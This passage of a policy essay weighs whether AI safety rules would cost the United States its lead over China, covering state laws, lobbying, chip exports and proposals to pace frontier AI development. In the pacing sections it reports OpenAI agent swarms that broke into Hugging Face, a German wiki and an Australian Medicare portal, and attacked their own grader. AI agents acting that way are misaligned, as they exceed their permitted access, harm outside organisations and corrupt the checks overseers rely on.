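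If each of the fifty states added 1% to the cost of training, the total increase would be 50%, and under the formula American developers would lose 64 to 129 days. Alexander considers a worse case, in which he has underestimated the cost of a rule by a factor of ten and legislators pass ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much, and the loss would be about four to seven months, which could use up most of an eight-month lead.

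He replies that other policies matter far more, above all the export controls on chips. By his account, giving those up could cut the American compute advantage from tenfold or more to about twofold, while doubling the cost of training would leave it at fivefold. Someone who cares about the lead therefore has good reason to worry about chips first. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the United States could lose part of its lead to chip sales and another part to regulation.

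Complying with fifty similar state laws would cost a company far less than fifty times as much as complying with one, because the laws overlap. A company tests a model once, not once per state, and it can use nearly the same safety framework in New York and California. Both states' laws also let a developer meet the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state agency has approved that rule for the purpose. California's law also bars its cities and counties from adding their own rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Fifty laws would still cost a good deal more than one, since each brings its own forms and its own regulator.

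Laws on different subjects overlap less. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), the essayist Rohit Krishnan's reply to Alexander, lists a Colorado law on discrimination, a Washington law on digital likenesses, a California law on disclosing training data and a Utah law that makes chatbots identify themselves as AI. A company with products in every state has to follow all of them. But most of these laws have little to do with the cost of training a frontier model, so it would be a mistake to assume that each one takes a few days from the lead and add up the delays.

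Krishnan also expects rules to grow once an agency exists to enforce them, citing financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the September 11 attacks. So far, though, legislatures have cut back the two best-known state AI laws. New York's removed the audits from the RAISE Act, and Colorado's replaced its AI law with a narrower one. But both acted before the laws took effect, which is much easier than cutting back a rule after an agency and a compliance industry have grown up around it.

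Alexander draws the opposite lesson from September 11. He argues that governments overreact after a disaster, so a light rule that prevents an AI disaster may also prevent much stricter rules. Both men could be right, since the attacks led to more aviation rules, which then stayed in place. In that case a modest safety rule is worthwhile if it makes a disaster noticeably less likely, but not if it only creates an agency.

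The objection that small rules accumulate is still a reason to track how much each new rule adds to those already in force. A tenth law that requires the same safety framework may add almost nothing, while the first law with a 30-day waiting period adds a delay of up to a month.

### Delay and staff

Krishnan's main criticism is that Alexander counts the salaries of evaluators, which are easy to measure, but not the speed a company loses when more people have to approve each decision. He points out that about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and he thinks they slow the business down by far more than 2.5%. He also wonders whether the young researchers AI companies compete to hire would want to do compliance work.

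Alexander had already multiplied the cost of testing by ten to allow for complexity, personnel and delay. It is uncertain whether ten is the right multiplier, because Alexander relies on what some employees told him and Krishnan does not measure how much the lawyers slow Facebook down. Facebook's lawyers also deal with everything from contracts to privacy suits, so they are a poor guide to what one law on catastrophic risk would do. Krishnan notes that the legal department presumably prevents enough trouble to be worth the loss of speed.

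A rule would have to make American progress one-sixth slower than China's for four years to use up an eight-month lead. It's hard to see how a duty to publish documents and report accidents could do that, especially at companies that already publish similar documents. A permit requirement for every large training run could slow progress that much, because researchers use the results of each run to decide what to try next. The objection therefore still holds against rules that interrupt research, but it is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

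### When the lead is narrow

Losing six days matters more if the lead is three months than if it is two years. Krishnan adds that if AI systems start improving themselves and the race is close, every month matters. If a six-day head start could be decisive, as Representative Brian Mast suggested in his example about security holes, then even a 2% increase in costs could erase it.

Nobody knows in advance how close the race will be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either the United States or China could win by any margin up to a year, with every margin equally likely. A six-day American delay would change the winner only if the United States would otherwise have won by less than six days, which has a 0.8% chance of happening. If the margin can be at most three months, the chance is about 3%.

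These chances are small but not zero. In the first case, the rule is worth having unless losing the race is more than about 120 times as bad as the harm the rule prevents. In the second case, the threshold is about 30 times.

This objection limits the small-burden claim more than the others do. The loss still matters, even if Alexander can reasonably say that 9.8 is nearly as good as 10. As the lead shrinks, supporters of a rule need to show a larger benefit to justify the same loss.

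### Rules that might protect the lead

Alexander replies to people who care about a 1% gap that nobody knows whether safety rules would widen or narrow it. Some rules could slow China down. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. A proposal to attach location tags to chips would help a government enforce a future agreement to pause AI development, but it would also make it harder to smuggle chips into China.

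If a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead and a security rule would delay development by six days, then by a rough calculation the rule makes up for the delay if it makes the theft 2.5 percentage points less likely. A theft would probably do less damage than that, because China would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model and train its successor, so the rule would have to reduce the risk by more.

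Krishnan replies that AI companies already guard their weights, which are worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress doesn't seem to depend on stealing them. Better security for weights also does little to prevent distillation, since a distiller only needs to ask the model questions. SB 53 requires a company to describe its security practices and follow them, but it sets no minimum level of security, so a company with weak practices could comply without improving them. The text of the law supports Alexander's point that safety rules can help the lead, but it gives little reason to think that SB 53 helps much.

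He also suggests that American caution might strengthen the people in China who want more attention to safety. That is possible, but it depends on how Chinese officials react, and he has no estimate of how likely this effect is.

### Rules on users

Alexander makes an exception to his claim that the burden is small for the AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024. The act mostly applied to organisations, such as employers, schools and hospitals, that use AI to make important decisions about people. They would have had to run a risk management programme, assess every year whether their systems might discriminate, tell people about the AI system and let them appeal against its decisions.

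A compute advantage doesn't help with rules like these. A hospital that gives up on AI because it fears a lawsuit gains nothing from American models having been trained with ten times as much compute. Alexander thinks some small organisations would never adopt AI, and large companies with good lawyers would take over some markets.

Suppose American models raise a firm's output by 20% and Chinese models raise it by 15%. If half the firms in each country use AI, and all firms are the same size, total output rises by 10% in the United States and 7.5% in China. If regulation then cuts the share of American firms using AI to a third, the American gain falls to 6.7%, which is less than China's even though the American models are still better.

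Alexander believes China plans to stay one or two years behind in models and win by putting them to work in factories, robots and weapons. Krishnan thinks Alexander's argument depends too much on this reading of Chinese intentions. He points out that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly. If Krishnan is right, China may compete harder on models than Alexander expects. Delays to American model development would then be more damaging, but rules that discourage American firms from using AI would still do harm.

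There is no direct evidence of how much harm the original Colorado law would have done, because it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Many people in the technology industry had said that companies would avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, but companies often make such predictions about laws they oppose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. The new law drops the broad risk programmes and concentrates on notices, records and human review. For example, an employer that rejects an applicant partly because of an AI tool will have 30 days to explain what part the tool played.

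## The case that the race is used to avoid regulation

Alexander takes the worry about China at face value and disputes only how much a safety rule would slow American developers. Other critics suspect that companies cite China because doing so helps them defeat rules they would oppose anyway. Their evidence is that companies have used the argument against a variety of measures, and that some people who make it also want to sell advanced chips to China.

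### Uses of the argument since 2018

In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. A press photographer captured his notes, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator suggested splitting up the company. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same point in 2019. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, collected Zuckerberg's notes and other examples up to 2022.

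The government sued in December 2020 to make Facebook sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. The judge found that the company, by then called Meta, was not a monopoly, partly because it competed with TikTok, which a Chinese company then owned. So Chinese competition did help the company avoid a breakup, but because it was evidence about the market, not because it was a threat to national security.

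Zuckerberg also applied the argument to privacy, telling senators that American companies could fall behind Chinese ones if rules held back technologies such as facial recognition. In 2021 Facebook shut down its own face recognition system, although no federal law required it to. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar case in 2022 against the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, saying the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". A House committee had approved the bill by 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A major obstacle was that Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians did not want it to override their state's stronger law.

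In 2021 and 2022, Congress considered antitrust bills that would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, limited their acquisitions and made it easier for users to move to a rival. One could have forced companies to sell parts of their business. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that the bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then made much the same argument in a letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Committees approved the bills, but neither chamber held a floor vote on them before that Congress ended in January 2023.

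The association was right that the limits on acquisitions would not apply to foreign rivals, because the House bills covered only platforms worth at least $600 billion with a large American user base, which in practice meant a handful of American companies. But it doesn't follow that China would gain if Facebook could no longer buy small competitors. President Biden's 2021 executive order on competition argued that the best answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China was also enforcing its own antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent at the time.

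California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. Transformer's investigation of AI lobbying, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of how they were used. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement.

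Opponents of regulation next targeted state AI laws in general. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters then failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill, and in December Trump issued his order against state laws. California's SB 53 still took effect the following month.

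The technology companies got the result they wanted on the break-up, the antitrust bills, the privacy bill and SB 1047. There is little sign that fear of China decided any of these, since the judge, Pelosi and Newsom all gave other reasons. Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on the race argument in 2025, and the Senate voted almost unanimously against them. The record strongly suggests that companies use the argument often, but offers little evidence that it works.

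### Who benefits from the argument

The AI Now Institute argues that, because of the race, policymakers now see technology companies as "strategic national assets", which lets the companies ask the government both to leave them alone and to fund them. It also describes how the race argument gained permanent institutions. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission on AI that Congress had set up. When the commission closed in October 2021, he founded a private organisation with the same goals and director.

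OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House shows how widely a company can apply the argument. The publication Transformer found that the submission mentioned China more than thirty times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

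Funding for the argument has also grown. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

These interests are a reason to give the companies' warnings little weight as testimony. A company that would save money if a bill failed is likely to oppose it whether or not the bill would help China, so the company's opposition is almost no evidence that it would. But the company's claims may still be true. If an AI company says that a permit system would delay every model by four months, a legislator can check how long permits take in similar systems without relying on the company's word.

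Transformer grants that some who warn about China are sincere. Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with close links to Anthropic. The foundation also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's chip export controls, which rested on the belief that the United States must stay ahead of China.

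The Biden administration believed in the race but didn't use it to avoid regulation. Its officials told reporters that they designed every move on AI to keep China from winning, yet Biden also ordered developers to report their safety tests. Alexander has no AI company to protect, and he too wants the United States to win. Companies may repeat the argument because it helps them, but that doesn't explain why so many other people believe it.

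### Does the race exist?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line, an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Moon landing ended the space race, but a country with the best military AI this year has to compete again next year. It could win for good only by conquering its rival or permanently stopping the rival's AI research, and few politicians who talk about "winning" would openly defend that as a war aim.

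They also argue that the leader helps the follower by going faster. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Other knowledge spreads through published papers, researchers who change jobs, and distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

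Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads rest on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. This exception is important because AI depends on those chips. The United States could have a durable lead in compute even if its lead in models keeps disappearing.

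The two professors accept that an American lead is worth having, but they want Congress to weigh that lead against safety, as it does with medicines or cars. They worry that talk of a race pushes laboratories to take risks or gives those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". An executive can say that China left the company no time for more tests, and outsiders cannot easily check this.

### Why Abiri thinks deregulation defeats itself

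Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, grants that national security is the right goal and asks whether removing safety rules achieves it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the view he attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring, so a country should win first and regulate later. He argues that this makes sense only if three things are true:

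1. The extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. Being first adds more security than lightly regulated development takes away.

Abiri disputes that a lead would last, citing how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much compute as China and nearly twelve times as much private AI investment. Abiri's reasons are that methods get cheaper, many developers publish their models, researchers move, and Chinese companies have adapted to the export controls. He concludes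 that if a lead lasts only months, a country that gives up safety rules to gain one accepts a permanent risk for a temporary advantage.

The test scores support this less well than they seem to. When the best models of both countries answer nearly all the questions correctly, the test can't show which is better. A gap of 1.7% also doesn't show how many months separate the two countries. And even a short lead can be valuable. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought a decisive military benefit, so his first step is not enough without the third.

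Abiri's reply is also hard to combine with Alexander's. Alexander thinks the lead is big enough to survive a small rule, while Abiri thinks it is too short-lived to justify giving up rules. Someone who fears China can answer that if the lead is so fragile, even a small rule might end it. Critics can use both replies if they specify that the large lead is in compute and the short-lived one is in model performance.

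Abiri argues that good rules often save developers time. For example, the median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let them charge companies fees and later made further reforms. This shows that a well-funded regulator is faster than a poorly funded one, but not that a review is faster than no review. He concedes that badly designed rules can be costly and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

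The last step is about security, which Abiri divides into three periods. In the near term, he expects cheap models to help hostile governments and criminals with propaganda, fraud and hacking. The usual defences are labels that show where an image came from, disclosure by platforms and liability for harm, and he argues that companies won't adopt these widely unless the law makes them. Within a few years, models may help many more people make biological weapons. Testing models before release and screening orders for synthetic DNA could reduce that danger, but both need enforcement. In the long term, a developer might build an AGI that it cannot control or recall, and a race leaves less time to discover this beforehand. In each period, a country that drops its rules gains a few months' lead, after which others have the same capabilities and it has weaker defences against them.

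Abiri's case is strongest when the danger comes from the American system itself. If an American laboratory loses control of a powerful model, China being six months behind does not make Americans any safer. His case is weaker on misuse. If leads disappear as quickly as his evidence suggests, a terrorist whom American safeguards stop can soon download a Chinese model instead, which supports the futility claim. He answers that countries need to coordinate their rules, but some domestic rules would help even without coordination. A company that screens DNA orders can catch a dangerous one whether the customer used an American model or a Chinese one.

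Few politicians hold the extreme view that he attacks. His argument works well against Andreessen, but less well against Johnson, who accepts independent auditors. He blames lobbying for the view's popularity, but also a common tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and the way each country's precautions alarm the other.

### Do the same people oppose selling chips to China?

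In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander suggests a way to test whether people who make the race argument are sincere. Someone who thinks that even a 1% loss of the American lead is intolerable should worry much more about selling China the chips it needs to catch up. His main example of someone who fails this test is Sacks, who opposed AI safety regulation while working to loosen export controls. Meta is a similar case, since it funds the American Edge Project's warnings about China, but Transformer reports that a trade group representing Meta, Amazon and Microsoft resisted tighter chip controls.

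The dispute in 2026 was mainly about the H200, a Nvidia chip from 2024 that is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips but better than anything China makes. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much new computing power each country would gain from chips produced in 2026:

| Exports to China | American advantage in new compute |
|---|---|
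| None, and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 times |

The ranges are wide partly because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, or how much developers would use a less precise kind of arithmetic that only the newer chips can speed up. The Institute for Progress separately estimated that sales of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip, could cut a 31-fold American advantage to less than fourfold, or even give China a slight lead. All these figures cover one year's new chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the American advantage in total compute at nine to twelve times.

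The effect depends heavily on quantity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed the difference between selling China a few hundred thousand chips of this class and selling it several million. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to license H200 sales case by case, capped at half the number sold in the United States. The government also takes 25% of the revenue. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calculated that China could buy computing power equal to about 890,000 H200s under the cap, while its own factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 that year.

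Buying up to the cap would therefore give China 3.3 times as much new compute as it could make itself. Under the conversion used earlier, that equals about six to twelve months, compared with three to six days for a safety rule that raises American training costs by 2%. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the sales, because China also has older chips and some that it smuggled in or rents abroad. But even a tenth of that effect, 19 to 38 days, would be several times the effect of the safety rule.

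### The reasons for selling

Nvidia has called the export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, but allowing the sales also has a rationale that doesn't depend on its profits. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for the United States to push China into building its own. If Huawei has the Chinese market to itself, it earns the money to improve its chips and can later sell them to the rest of the world. AI Frontiers proposes a limited version, in which American companies could sell only chips that match those China already mass-produces.

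CNAS opposes the sales but concedes that if American compute keeps tripling every year and exports stay fixed, the American lead will still widen, though by less than it would without the sales.

The main reply is that American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's. The Institute for Progress argues that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, so Huawei will sell all it can make anyway, and that Beijing will protect Huawei if necessary. Beijing's conduct gives each side some support. Early in 2026, officials reportedly told Chinese companies not to buy H200s "unless necessary". Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes Chinese fears of depending on a supply that Washington can cut off. If Chinese officials are limiting purchases to protect Huawei, they seem to agree with Sacks that American chips would take business from it, but they also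 seem unlikely to let that happen on a large scale.

Alexander shows that two other arguments for selling chips undermine the case against safety rules. One is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese researchers to become more efficient. If so, a rule that made training more expensive should make American researchers more efficient too. The other is that too large an American lead would frighten China into working harder, in which case a rule that slightly narrowed the lead would be welcome. Sacks's argument about Huawei doesn't have this problem.

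### American chip policy in late 2026

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that the companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. Far fewer chips may have reached China. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

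That month, the administration also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Bessent, who had said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, then said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits.

Many in Congress disagreed. The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the measure, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Support for it grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came under scrutiny over his ties to a company under government investigation for possibly diverting chips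 to China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described related bills to require location trackers on some chips and restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported on December 9 that the annual defence bill before Congress included language from all three bills.

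Some people who warn about China pass Alexander's test, including Banks, who wants to keep the best chips from the country he fears. Trump partly passes, because he refused to sell Blackwell chips but allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. Passing doesn't prove that someone is disinterested. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors.

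Failing the test would not make the race argument false either. Even if every opponent of a ten-month halt owned shares in Nvidia, the halt could still make the United States lose its lead. But the test can show which version of the argument a person is relying on. Sacks says that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", and someone who measures the race by market share can consistently oppose both export controls and safety rules, since both can cost American companies sales. That person is making the cost claim, but someone who supports large chip sales to China will find it much harder to make the harm claim, that a Chinese lead would be a catastrophe.

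## The case for slowing down by less than the lead

Dario Amodei accepts much of the race argument. He believes that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous and that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he thinks a leading country can slow down without falling behind, as long as it loses less time than its lead. This approach, called pacing, means deliberately developing frontier models more slowly than possible, without stopping. Unlike supporters of a small tax or rule, who say it would hardly slow anyone, supporters of pacing want to slow developers, so they have to show that the United States' lead is long enough to allow it.

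### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down now. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more of the work to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, which in its full form would mean a model designing and training the next one without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point, but its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

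His other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his personal forecast. He adds that milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

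He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that worry him, so researchers could now make use of extra time. He believes another year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

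The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Antitrust law makes some of this difficult without help from governments.
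3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other steps depend on the first, because a company that promises to slow down can't prove it has done so unless an outsider can see what it is training.

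### Why China limits the plan

Amodei writes that any American slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, above all China. He expects Chinese projects to overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. Shultz (2026) quotes and criticises the "limited by the lead" passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

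China is Amodei's hardest problem because he wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the American lead. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an article by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, puts the lead in models at six to nine months. Amodei therefore needs to lengthen the lead, slow China down as well, or persuade China to slow down by agreement.

Amodei wants to lengthen the lead with export controls. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that, in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants measures against unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies. In May, Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) estimated that tighter controls and action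 against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, almost exactly the length of the slowdown he wants. Without the controls, a slowdown that long would break his own limit of slowing down by less than the lead.

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes safety harder. When a rival seems close behind, companies release products sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. On this view, export controls give American companies more time and make them more likely to use it.

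*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. But Amodei also wants to stop the copying. The more he succeeds, the less an American slowdown would hold China back, so he can't count the full benefit of both measures.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposed putting part of the plan into law. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His most novel proposal is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

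During the wait, the company could still sell the new model, and its researchers could keep working with the previous one. The rule slows only the loop in which each model helps to build the next. If every model had to wait 90 days before working on its successor, this loop could produce about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule would therefore have little effect on a company that releases a major model once a year, and a much larger effect on one whose AI could produce a better model every month.

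The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

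If China did not slow down at all, a two-month delay would use up between a fifth and a third of a six-to-nine-month lead, and a delay of three and a half to five months would use up roughly 40% to 80%. On these estimates, the proposal fits within the lead, but at the upper end it leaves little room for a second rule of the same size.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment, and is delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that 14-day waits would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to them throughout. It estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.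 Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens the company's offer to slowing to 85 kilometres an hour.

*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the other proposed rules, which are broader. They would require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, testing, and embedded evaluators, and would let a government agency block a release or even a training run. Amodei would set the general pace by having the agency hold back models that reach certain abilities before their safeguards are good enough. He prefers this to a cap on research compute because it rewards companies for making models safer.

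A capability threshold is harder to fit within the lead than a fixed wait. It causes no delay if safeguards improve quickly, but otherwise the agency could hold a model back for years. If a model is still unsafe when China has nearly caught up, Amodei's limit on slowing down suggests ending the delay, while the threshold requires continuing it. He has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this doesn't settle what to do about a model that only needs another year of work.

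Lifland thinks this conflict is likely. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing, a fallback close to Amodei's plan.

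### Can the United States afford it?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can do it without losing its lead. He concludes that it probably can, because its main advantage is in compute. The US lead in research is a few months, and a rival can erase much of it by copying. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and he thinks that advantage would take years to overcome.

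A single American laboratory has a smaller advantage, presumably because more American companies share the national total. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which lets it run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. Its research speeds up by less than that, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can choose the next. Parrack puts the gain in speed at about 1.9 times, if both laboratories have equally capable models.

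That is close to the square root of 3.5. The table applies the same square-root rule to an American laboratory that moves some of its compute out of research, assuming both laboratories now devote the same share of their compute to research.

| Research compute the American laboratory keeps | Its research compute, relative to the Chinese one | Its research speed, relative to the Chinese one |
|---|---|---|
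| All | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |

An American laboratory could thus take more than two-fifths of its compute out of research and still work faster than its rival. Parrack suggests using that compute for safety and security. He argues that the United States could even let China catch up and then match China's research speed with a fraction of American compute.

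A compute cap can cut research by more than this advantage makes up for. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's compute, which they estimate would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year. In their example of a company's accounts, such research uses 64% of compute. Cutting that share to 15% would leave an American laboratory with about 0.8 times its Chinese rival's research compute, and it would work about 10% more slowly than the rival. The United States would stay ahead for a while, but its lead would shrink.

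The 1.9 figure has a weakness. If American laboratories did research nearly twice as fast, their lead should have been growing quickly, but it is still a matter of months. Distillation and other copying may partly explain why. Parrack also expects compute to matter more as AI systems do more of the research, so his estimate may describe the next few years better than the last few. It is still a forecast, and a government would want to see the lead widen before relying on it.

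### Slower research, wider use

Pacing, as Parrack uses the term, limits research but not the use of AI. Chips a company stops using for research can run existing models for customers, public services or the armed forces. He argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

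The ratio could be even higher. Suppose China has one unit of compute and puts half of it into research, while the United States has nine units and also puts half a unit into research. China has half a unit left for using AI, and the United States has eight and a half, or 17 times as much. If four American laboratories each put half a unit into research, the United States would have seven units left, still 14 times as much as China.

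America's advantage in compute helps less if Chinese models are better. Nine average hackers may not find the flaw that one excellent hacker finds, and extra copies of a weaker model may also miss what a better model would find. Anthropic considers the ability of a country's best models more important than how widely the country uses them. American compute also belongs mostly to companies with customers around the world, so the US government could not put all of it to military use at short notice.

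### Time saved by avoiding accidents

Parrack also argues that pacing might lose no time, because haste causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents also took over a German software wiki and got into a Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations of its agents' misconduct. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) makes the same claim with the slogan "smooth AI is fast AI".

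These are real losses, and a two-month delay that prevented a two-month stoppage would lose no time overall. But an accident at one laboratory doesn't necessarily reduce the national lead. If OpenAI stops for two months while Anthropic and Google continue, the best American model may still arrive on the same date. Preventing an accident saves more of the lead if it would have hit the leading company, or been so serious that the government stopped them all. The saving also depends on what companies do with the extra time, because a laboratory that trains models more slowly but keeps the same weak test environment may have the same accident later.

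### Three ways the compute argument could fail

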